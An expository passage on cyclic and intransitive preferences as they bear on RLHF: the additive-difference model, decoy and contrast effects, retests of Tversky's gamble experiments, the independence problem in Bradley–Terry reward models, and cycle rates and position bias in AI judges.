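Neither guarantee is likely to cover every prompt. A single line may be realistic when responses differ mainly in length or formality, but responses often differ in several ways at once. Majorities can then form a cycle even if each labeller has a favourite combination and likes responses less the further they are from it. The headache labellers disagreed about directness, coverage and the risk of self-diagnosis, and no single scale captured all three.

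## How does the contrast between two responses change which one is preferred?

The labellers in the headache example each had a fixed ranking, but a labeller's opinion of a response can also depend on what she compares it with. The two-sentence answer about wine stains may look efficient next to a rambling one and thin next to a detailed one. This is a contrast effect, a shift in how someone judges an item caused by the item beside it or by one she saw earlier.

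Contrast can change which response is preferred in at least three ways. The other response can change how much weight a feature gets, so that accuracy matters most in one comparison and tone in another. A third option can change the choice between the first two. Responses a labeller has already seen can shift the standard she applies to later ones.

Some kinds of contrast don't change how responses are ranked. Suppose every response has an overall quality, and seeing two together makes the better one look better and the worse one look worse. If A's quality is 5 and B's is 4, A might look like a 5.5 and B like a 3.5, which doubles the gap but keeps A ahead. If this happens with every pair, the better response is picked more often, but the order stays the same and a reward function can still match it. If contrast stretches some gaps more than others, the Bradley–Terry model may predict the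 preference rates badly, but there is still no cycle. Cycles become possible when the features that count in judging a response depend on which other response it is compared with.

### When the rival changes the weights

In *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, Kivetz and Simonson (2000) produced preference cycles by leaving out information. They described products such as health clubs and portable computers by three features, but left out a different feature for each of the three options, so people could compare any two options directly on only one feature. For example, the description of health club A didn't give the driving time, so people could compare driving times only between B and C. They set the values so that A was better than B on the feature given for both, B was better than C on theirs, and C was better than A on theirs. Kivetz and Simonson expected people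 to give extra weight to whichever feature they could compare directly.

In one test, 94 people made all three choices between computers, mixed in with unrelated questions. The expected cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, was made by 28% of them, and only one person made the reverse cycle. The expected cycle was less common for yogurt (14%) and cordless phones (12%), but only one of those 273 people made the reverse cycle. Random mistakes can't easily explain the result for computers. If everyone had a consistent ranking and the same chance of making a mistake on each pair, at most 15% would make a cycle in a given direction, whatever that chance was.

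Kivetz and Simonson also had a different group choose between each pair of computers. Computer A won 62% of the choices against B, B won 64% against C, and C won 79% against A. These shares add up to 2.05, but the sum can't exceed 2 if everyone's rankings are consistent. However, each group had only about 60 people, so the excess could be chance. The responses of people who made all three choices are better evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences.

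In another study, 115 museum visitors wrote down the reasons for their choices. They cited a feature 59% of the time when both options had a value for it, and 40% of the time when only one did. They were also inconsistent about missing values, counting one against an option in 20% of cases when the option was worse on the shared feature, but in only 10% when it was better. People who considered each feature's importance before choosing were less affected by the missing information. Telling labellers which qualities matter most might have a similar effect.

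Model responses rarely make exactly the same points, so labellers may be unable to compare them directly. A labeller can compare the advice in two answers about a headache if both recommend a painkiller, but not if one only says to phone a doctor.

### A cycle from three scores

Reweighting can produce a cycle even when no information is missing. Suppose a labeller scores three responses on accuracy, clarity and tone.

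| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If she adds up the scores, the responses tie. But suppose large differences catch her attention, so she squares each difference and keeps its sign. A lead of 2 points then counts as +4, and a deficit of 1 point counts as −1.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Total of signed squares | Winner by features won |
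| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x against y | +2 | −1 | −1 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so x wins | y, 2 to 1 |
| y against z | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, so y wins | z, 2 to 1 |
| z against x | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so z wins | x, 2 to 1 |

With squared differences, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. She uses the same rule every time, but squaring the differences weights each feature by the size of its gap. Accuracy therefore gets double weight when she compares x with y, clarity when she compares y with z, and tone when she compares z with x.

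If she instead prefers whichever response is better on more features, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. This rule is majority voting with the three features as voters, so it can produce a cycle for the same reason that majority voting among three labellers can.

The cycle with squared differences doesn't depend on the tie. If x's accuracy rises to 3.5, x has the highest sum, 6.5. But z still beats x, because its lead of 2 on tone counts as 4, while its deficits of 1.5 and 1 count as 2.25 and 1, for a total of 3.25. The cycle disappears only when x's accuracy reaches about 3.73.

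### Tversky's condition for transitivity

Tversky described a general version of this kind of choice, called the additive-difference model. The chooser first finds the difference between the two options on each feature. She then applies a function φ to each difference, which gives the size of the advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. With three features, she prefers x to y when

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + φ₃(d₃) > 0,

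where d₁ is x's value on the first feature minus y's, and so on. Each φ is continuous and increasing, and reversing a difference reverses its effect, so φ(−d) = −φ(d). The signed square meets these conditions. Counting features won is a limiting case, in which φ jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.

Tversky proved that whether the preferences are always transitive depends on the number of features:

- With one feature, they always are.
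- With two features, they are only if both functions have the same shape, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more features, they are only if every function is a straight line.

If each difference between two responses' features counts in proportion to its size, the chooser prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of features, so that sum is a reward function.

To see why three features are so restrictive, suppose the same φ applies to all of them. Gaining 1 point of accuracy and losing 1 point of clarity is an even trade, and so is gaining another point of accuracy and losing 1 point of tone. If ties are transitive, the final response must tie with the original, although it is 2 points better on accuracy and 1 point worse on both clarity and tone. So φ(2) must equal φ(1) + φ(1). The same argument works for gains of any size, so φ must be a straight line. The signed square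 fails because φ(2) is 4 and φ(1) + φ(1) is 2.

Two features can't produce a cycle if both use the same φ, because a gain on one then outweighs a loss on the other exactly when the gain is larger, whatever the shape of φ. They can produce one if the functions differ. Tversky's example is an employer who hires the applicant with the higher IQ unless the gap is 3 points or less, in which case she hires the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience respectively. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because the IQ gap is now 6 points. Tversky used this rule to design the gambles for his 1969 experiment.

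Under the theorem, if the functions don't meet the condition, some possible set of options will produce a cycle. But a given set of responses may contain no such options, and a slight curve in φ might matter only when the responses are very closely matched.

Tversky also extended the model to probabilities. If the labeller's chance of picking x over y is the logistic function σ of the total, a total of 2 means that she picks x 88% of the time. In the example, she would also pick y over z 88% of the time and z over x 88% of the time. These three probabilities add up to 2.64, so no mix of consistent rankings could explain her choices, because the sum for any such mix is at most 2.

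He suggested that people are more likely to compare feature by feature when they see the options one feature at a time, and to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one after another. His example was an election campaign that presents either one issue or one candidate at a time. If he was right, asking labellers to score responses separately should produce fewer cycles than side-by-side comparison. But comparing feature by feature also has advantages. It is easier to compare two levels of accuracy than to work out what accuracy and tone are worth together, and a response that is slightly better on every feature is easy to spot.

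### Regret theory

Regret theory applies a similar idea to gambles. A person considers what each gamble would pay in every possible state of the world, such as each number on a die, and how much she would regret having chosen the other one. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested a version in which large differences count disproportionately, as they do with the signed square. The difference between £3 and £1 counts for more than the differences between £3 and £2 and between £2 and £1 combined.

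The scores in the example can therefore also describe three gambles, with accuracy, clarity and tone replaced by three equally likely states and the scores by payoffs in pounds. Each gamble pays £1, £2 or £3 with equal probability, so the three are identical under a theory based only on the odds. But someone who squares the differences prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because the gambles pay different amounts in the same state.

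Loomes and colleagues gave 200 people pairs of gambles and paid each person according to one of their answers, chosen at random. People could look back and change their answers. In one set, A offered a 40% chance of £10 and £3 otherwise, B offered a 70% chance of £7.50 and £1 otherwise, and C paid £5 for certain. Under regret theory, people can choose B over A, C over B and A over C, but not the reverse cycle. Of the 100 people who saw this set, 28 chose the first cycle and one chose the reverse.

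Each person saw five such sets. Of these people, 98 had cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the other, 11 in both and 72 in neither. Slips could explain some of the imbalance, because common rankings may be one slip away from the predicted cycle but two away from the reverse. But 28% is again more than equal slip rates could produce. Even so, between 71% and 86% of the answers to each set were transitive.

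### When a third option changes the choice

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto showed that adding an option almost nobody wants can make another option more popular. They asked 153 business students to choose between products such as cars, beers and televisions. In one problem, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and the other cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, which made it clearly worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

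Adding a decoy raised the share of the option that clearly beat it by about 9 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only 2% of choices went to a decoy. The effect was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, with the favoured options' share falling from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues thought some students had repeated their earlier choices.

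In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but clearly worse one is added. The effect may depend on describing products with a few numbers. Researchers who tried to repeat several demonstrations with pictures or real products couldn't reproduce them. Labellers have to read model responses rather than compare a few numbers, so it's hard to predict how strong the effect would be there.

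The attraction effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between A and B doesn't depend on whether a third option is present. But it doesn't require a cycle in pairwise choices. When a student sees only two beers, she might choose the expensive one over the cheap one, and either of them over the decoy. These pairwise choices form a total order, so a reward function could match all of them, even if she switches to the cheap beer when all three are available.

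A cycle always violates the condition. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she picks A when she sees all three, adding B has reversed her choice between A and C. The same problem arises if she picks B or C.

### Near-identical responses

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences between texts violate independence of irrelevant alternatives because almost any text can be reworded without changing what it says. Suppose a model has to guess someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. "Dog" and "cat" should each get half the picks. If we add "feline" as a third answer, "dog" should keep its half, while "cat" and "feline" share the rest. But the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists makes each answer's share proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the three rewards are equal, adding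 "feline" lowers the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

When similar responses split the vote, a reward model can give a higher score to the less popular kind of response. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, and labellers always choose from two nearly identical short answers and one long one. The short answers get 30% each and the long one gets 40%. To match these shares, the long answer's reward must be higher than each short answer's by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If labellers instead compare one short answer with the long one, the short answer wins 60% to 40%, and its reward is higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

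Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the labellers, with instructions that led it to prefer the informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When it was trained instead on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The reported results cover only this prompt and involve no human labellers, though Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results.

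This failure can happen without a contrast effect. Each person can have fixed tastes, and the majority preferences in the example are transitive, with the two short answers tied above the long one. The mistake comes from fitting the wrong formula to choices from lists of three or more responses. Standard RLHF mostly avoids it by using pairs, and Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could also convert choices from longer lists into pairs.

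Some methods that compare responses in pairs can still favor an idea because there are more ways to express it. Inclusive learning, which tries to make a model's responses reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the log-probability of each response as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, but there are 10 ways to express the first and 100 ways to express the second. To match people's choices between individual responses, each version of the first idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each version of the second. The 10 versions of the first idea then have a combined weight of 15, against 100 for the second, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

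### When earlier responses shift the standard

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) studied how options people have already seen affect their later choices. They asked about 100 students to choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. In the first three choices, an extra coupon cost one group $5 in cash and the other group $15. Both groups then faced the same choices, in which an extra coupon cost $10. This seemed expensive to the group that had seen $5 coupons, and they chose the gift with more cash 73% of the time, compared with 47% for the other group.

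Labellers who have just read several excellent responses might likewise become harder to please. That alone wouldn't produce a cycle, since a labeller could still apply a consistent ranking at any given moment. But if her standard shifts between comparisons, she may use a different ranking for each pair, and her choices among A, B and C could then form a cycle. Showing the pairs in random order would stop the shift from systematically favouring one response in a particular pair.

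Letting other options influence a choice can be reasonable. Simonson and Tversky found a similar effect with computers, where people were more willing to pay for extra memory if they had just seen memory at a higher price. They point out that a buyer could use those prices to judge whether a deal is good. The effect is harder to justify with the gifts, because seeing a $5 coupon doesn't change how much someone will enjoy a book.

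A labeller can also learn something from one response that changes how she judges the other. If one answer about wine stains warns that hot water can set the stain, she has a good reason to mark down another answer that recommends hot water. She might have preferred that second answer if she had compared it with one that didn't mention hot water. Her choices could then form a cycle because she knew different things in each comparison. Letting her read all three responses before making any comparisons would remove this cause, but it wouldn't stop her from giving more weight to whichever feature differs most between the two responses she is comparing.

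## Does a single judge, human or AI, have cyclic preferences?

A labeller who weights features differently in each comparison could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It is hard to show that real people have such preferences, because someone with transitive preferences can also choose in a cycle by making mistakes or changing their mind. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell these cases apart, mostly using choices between small gambles. The same problem now arises with language models that judge responses.

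### Tversky's experiment

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles, each of which paid either one prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles differed by 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on a disc, and by 25 cents in the prize, which is easy to read. Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in chances and take the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The chances for a and e differed by 4/24, which is easier to notice, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.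 The employer who hires on experience unless the IQ gap is more than 3 points follows the same kind of rule, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test. For the main experiment, Tversky invited only the eight who chose the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also chose e over a. They came once a week for five weeks and saw all ten pairs four times in each session, so each person made 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed the pairs with other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session, participants played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

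One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, one participant described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

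Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce cycles reliably, not how common they are, so it made sense to select people who seemed prone to them. He also gave a shorter test to 36 students he had not screened. With the original gambles, 13 of them met the screening criterion. Only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents. The number who met the criterion therefore depended a good deal on how he spaced the options.

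### Rankings that change over time

Tversky tested for cycles using the option a person chose most of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that majorities among one person's choices can form a cycle for the same reason that majorities among different people can. Each of Tversky's participants might have ranked the gambles consistently on any one occasion but changed the ranking between occasions.

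Someone forced to choose between two gambles they find equally good might pick each about half the time. If several pairs are this close, small random departures from one half can easily produce a majority cycle.

Tversky also made a statistical error by comparing his results with a chi-square distribution, which isn't valid for hypotheses that only set limits on the probabilities, such as "at least one half". The psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one participant's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't consider that each person might have a mix of rankings.

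Regenwetter and colleagues tested that possibility using the triangle inequality, which sets 20 limits on the choice rates for five options. The participant described above exceeded the limits. His five choice rates around the cycle add up to 4.10, while a mix of rankings can reach at most 4. With only 20 choices per pair, however, chance alone would produce violations this large about a third of the time. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limits, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline.

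They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets, one with equal average payouts and one with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student again made 20 choices per pair. Only one student exceeded the limits significantly, and only on the two sets of cash gambles. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations, so it probably missed few large ones.

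Many other studies count cyclic triples. The count is hard to interpret, because a single inconsistency can create one cycle or many. Suppose someone's choices among 102 items follow a consistent ranking except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cyclic triple if the two items are two places apart in the ranking, but 100 if they are first and last. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, the two sets of choices that failed their test contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while sets that passed contained from 0 to 55.

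Slips also add to the count of cycles. If someone firmly ranks three options but slips on a share e of her choices between pairs, she produces a cycle e(1 − e) of the time, which reaches 25% when she chooses at random. A count of cycles is therefore evidence of cyclic preferences only if we know how often the person slips.

### Asking the same question twice

The triangle inequality can also give misleading results. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes examples in which the standard tests give the wrong answer. The table compares two of these examples with the adviser who changes buildings.

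| How the person chooses | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B, each a third of the time | 67% | 67% | 67% | Fails | Holds |
| Always ranks A, B, C, but slips 10% of the time on A–B, 10% on B–C and 30% on A–C | 90% | 90% | 30% | Holds | Fails |
| Has a cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third, and the ranking A, B, C a third | 67% | 67% | 33% | Holds | Holds |

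The third person is the only one who ever has cyclic preferences, and only she passes both tests. The second person's rates match those of the other adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' example, so someone who follows a single ranking but makes some mistakes can produce rates that no mix of rankings can produce without mistakes.

Birnbaum's alternative, a true-and-error model, estimates how often people slip by comparing their answers to the same question asked twice in a short session. It assumes that their true preferences stay the same during the session, so if the two answers differ, one of them is a slip. With a slip rate of e, the answers differ 2e(1 − e) of the time, so if they differ 18% of the time, e is 10%. The rate can vary between questions, since some are harder than others.

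Three options give three pairs and eight possible patterns of preference, two of which are cycles. The model estimates how often each pattern is the person's true one, then tests whether ruling out both cycles makes the fit much worse. Much of the evidence comes from repeated choices. Someone who has a firm ranking but chooses against it 10% of the time will produce a cycle in 9% of triples, but will produce the same cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone whose true preferences are cyclic will keep repeating the same cycle.

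The model can go wrong if people change their true preferences within a session, because it will count the change as a slip. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test still gave the right answer about transitivity when this happened. The model also doesn't explain why someone has cyclic preferences.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used this method to retest Tversky's gambles on a much larger group. They showed every pair twice, with the gambles' positions swapped. When they gave the chances of winning as numbers, only 5 of 417 students repeated Tversky's cycle on gambles a, c and e. With prizes 100 times as large, only 1 of 327 did. Using the model, they estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second truly had cyclic preferences in either direction. In all ten pairs, most people chose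 the gamble with the better chance of winning.

Tversky had shown chances only as discs, so Birnbaum and Gutierrez tried discs with another 661 people. The estimate was between 1% and 2% when numbers accompanied the discs, and about 6% when they didn't. Many more people met Tversky's looser screening criterion. Among online recruits who saw only discs, 54 of 201 (27%) met it, not far below the 36% among Tversky's unscreened students.

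Even these cycles might not come from the rule Tversky proposed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked students to choose between a gamble paying $7.25 or $1.25 and one paying $4.25 or $3.25. The chance of the larger amount was 5% for both gambles in one version and 95% for both in another. Someone who compares the gambles one feature at a time should ignore a chance they share and so choose the same way in both versions. But of the 37 students who met Tversky's criterion, 26 consistently switched. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that the cycles arose in perception, because people saw similar discs as equal and then weighed chances and prizes together in the ordinary way.

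### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for cycles with different gambles in an experiment on regret theory. Slips can explain all the cycles they found, but only if people slip more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose everyone truly ranked C above B above A, and mistakenly chose A over C 28% of the time but hardly ever slipped on the other two pairs. Then 28% would choose the predicted cycle and almost nobody would choose the reverse, which is what happened on one set of gambles. Economists who tried to explain such results this way needed slip rates above 25%, which seems high. But the experiment can't rule out such rates, because it didn't measure how often people would change their answers if asked again.

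The economists David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna designed gambles for a different theory in 2018. In one set, described by Birnbaum, every outcome is equally likely:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y always pays £10.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

If the gambles' outcomes are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. As with Efron's dice, anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

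Butler and Pogrebna gave 11 such sets to 100 people and asked every question twice. They found some of the predicted cycles, but more in the opposite direction. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data with a true-and-error model and estimated that 11% of true preference patterns were the predicted cycle and about 18% were the opposite one. The evidence for cycles was significant in 4 of the 11 sets.

These figures come from a whole group, so they could mean that a few people nearly always have cyclic preferences or that many people sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum took the four sets that had produced the most cycles and gave them to 24 students over 30 short sessions. Each question appeared twice per session, or 60 times in all. One marble decided the outcome of both gambles in a pair, which made it easier to see how often each would pay more. Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to be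 answering at random.

Seven of the remaining 22 students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Cycles made up about 14% of all true patterns, 9% in the predicted direction and 5% in the other. One student appeared to have the predicted cycle 95% of the time. Another gave various patterns for most of the experiment, then chose the predicted cycle on every set in each of the last eight sessions. This student's overall choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality on all four sets and weak stochastic transitivity on three, so the older tests would have missed the cycles. But for 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was transitive.

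The students also changed their preferences gradually. They contradicted themselves on 13.5% of repeated questions within a session and on 18.1% between sessions, and for most of them the rate rose with the time between sessions. Regenwetter and colleagues' significance test assumes that choices are independent, which doesn't fit this pattern. Birnbaum's model also failed to fit the answers of three students, including the one who switched to the cycle near the end.

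Most people's choices are transitive most of the time. But the experiments support the claim that some people have cyclic preferences between carefully constructed options, at least some of the time, and that slips or changing rankings don't explain all of the cycles. That is narrower than what researchers often attribute to Tversky. Estimates of how common cycles are vary a lot, even for the same gambles. On the set above, the opposite cycle made up 51% of true patterns in Butler and Pogrebna's data but only 2% in Birnbaum's.

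Few of these gambles resemble a choice between two answers to a question. An experiment from 2015 comes closer, because its options had unfamiliar features or missing information, as model responses often do. Johannes Müller-Trede, its lead author, later reanalysed the results with the true-and-error model and told Birnbaum that 5 of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of the expected cycle. Kivetz and Simonson asked each question only once, but this result makes the cycles they found with missing information more believable.

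### Counting cycles in AI judges

Language models now supply many of the comparisons that developers use to train and evaluate other models. They are easier to test than people, because researchers can repeat a question as often as they like without earlier questions affecting the answer. But an AI judge can produce cycles for reasons unrelated to the content of the responses. Its verdicts can vary at random, although setting the model's temperature to zero removes most of this variation. It can also have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the pair. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A.

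Three studies report how often AI judges produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a baseline model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used questions that need long explanatory answers. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used RewardBench 2, where most prompts come with one good response and three worse ones.

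| Study | Judge | Released | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 21% to 23% of triples |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 2023 | 4% to 8% of triples |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2024 | 4.7% of testable triples |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 12.2% of testable triples |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 15.3% of testable triples |
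| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 6.7% of prompts with four responses |

Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, and the rates aren't directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues exclude a triple as untestable if the answer that appears in the first two comparisons wins both, because the third verdict then can't complete a cycle. This makes their rates higher than if they had counted all triples. Liu and colleagues count a prompt if any of its four responses form a cycle. Without ties, such a prompt has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so 6.7% of prompts corresponds to between 1.7% and 3.4% of triples.

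For comparison, a judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples and in 62.5% of prompts with four responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo is therefore not much better than a coin, but the other judges in the table are far more consistent.

### Position bias and other causes

Xu and colleagues did the most to separate cycles from position bias and random variation. They set the temperature to zero and showed the judge each pair twice in each order. They then averaged the probabilities the judge gave each response instead of recording a single verdict.

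For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs when the responses switched order. Averaging the two orders cancels much of this bias, but if the judge can barely tell the responses apart, the average will be close to one half and small variations will decide the winner. That would explain why its cycle rate is so close to the rate coin flips would produce.

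GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order. It produced the most cycles, 8.45%, when the three models that wrote the responses were about equally strong, and 4% when they clearly differed in strength. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced its cycles by 17% to 44%. But some cycles remained even when its verdicts on all three pairs were the same in both orders, so position bias can't be the only cause.

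Occasional errors could explain these remaining cycles without a systematic rule like Tversky's. A judge with a firm ranking that got 4% to 9% of pairs wrong would produce cycles about as often as GPT-4-Turbo did. In a person, we could detect such errors by asking again. But a model at temperature zero may make the same error every time, so we can't reliably infer a cycle's cause from the fact that it repeats. The cause matters less to a developer who trains on the verdicts, since they form a cycle either way.

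Giving the judge a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare a tie increased both.

The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions to compare whole models. Among 20 models, they found no case in which one beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. The win rates still didn't quite fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Departures like this can affect a ranking based on a fixed opponent even when there are no cycles. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. The same problem could affect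 rewards computed by comparing every response with one fixed reference.

Jahan and colleagues ran each comparison three times at temperature zero and used the majority verdict, which should remove most random variation. They tested for position bias by swapping the order of the answers and checking how well the judges still agreed with people. Agreement fell by about 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, the two judges with the most cycles, and rose by half a point for GPT-4o. This suggests that position bias contributes to cycles, but the change in agreement is a rough measure of that bias, because a judge could change many verdicts without changing its overall agreement with people. Although the dataset contains 1.3 million human comparisons, they report cycle rates only for the AI judges, so the study doesn't show whether people are more consistent.

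A judge with fewer cycles isn't necessarily a better judge. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest conflict rate of the judges they tested but poor accuracy, while GPT-5 had the highest accuracy and a relatively low conflict rate. They also tested Qwen3-32B with several versions of its instructions. Of the four versions they compared in detail, the most accurate picked the better response 85.7% of the time and produced conflicts on 6.7% of prompts, while the least accurate picked it 76.8% of the time and produced conflicts on only 2.3%. Four versions of one judge's instructions are too few to establish a general trade-off, but one is plausible, because a judge that always picked the longer response would almost never produce a cycle and would often be wrong.

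### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* attributes cycles in a language model's choices to a mix of rankings, each consistent on its own, like those of the adviser who changes buildings. The paper suggests that a model absorbs many people's views, first from its training text and then from its labellers.

The study tested seven open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and several versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The models chose which joke is funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair in both orders, with four wordings of the question and random labels for the options, and answered each version repeatedly.

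The study mainly tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the majority for A over C to be at least as large as the majorities for A over B and B over C. Every model failed on every task it completed, even when the analysis held the wording and order fixed. So the answers are hard to explain as random variation around a single ranking, at least if the variation is the same for every item. But preferences can fail this condition without forming a cycle, as in the example of the response with a typo, so the result doesn't mean cycles were common. The study does give one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

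The authors then fitted a model in which each answer either comes from one of several Bradley–Terry rankings or is purely random. This model often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings, which counts common ones more heavily than rare ones, ranged from one to nearly five. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the driverless car and about three for jokes.

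A better fit doesn't show that the rankings correspond to different sets of values. The mixture needed almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Uneven knowledge or different ways of guessing seem more likely explanations there. The mixture also can't explain why Gemma 3 12B failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity on jokes, cities and isotopes. It used a single ranking for each of those tasks, and a single Bradley–Terry ranking always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with random answers mixed in.

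## How often do diverse labellers form a majority cycle?

The headache example showed that three consistent people can form a majority cycle, but not how often real groups of labellers do. Swamy and colleagues write that preferences pooled from many raters are unlikely to be transitive. They cite *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954), which contains a single experiment, mainly about individuals.

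### Three imaginary marriage partners

*Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May, a mathematician, asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. So x beat y, y beat z, and z beat x, each on two of the three qualities. May knew that majority voting could produce cycles, and wanted to see whether conflicting criteria could do the same to one person's preferences.

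Seventeen students, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May thought they had picked whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. Kivetz and Simonson later found a similar rate, 28%, for computers. Both rates are too high to explain by slips that are equally likely on every pair. But May didn't let students say they were indifferent, and some later authors blamed the cycles on this.

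Intransitive choices can disappear when people are asked again. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. Moscati reports that Rose found 341 intransitive patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set didn't recur. Rose attributed the patterns that didn't recur to carelessness, and the rest to crimes that the students found about equally serious.

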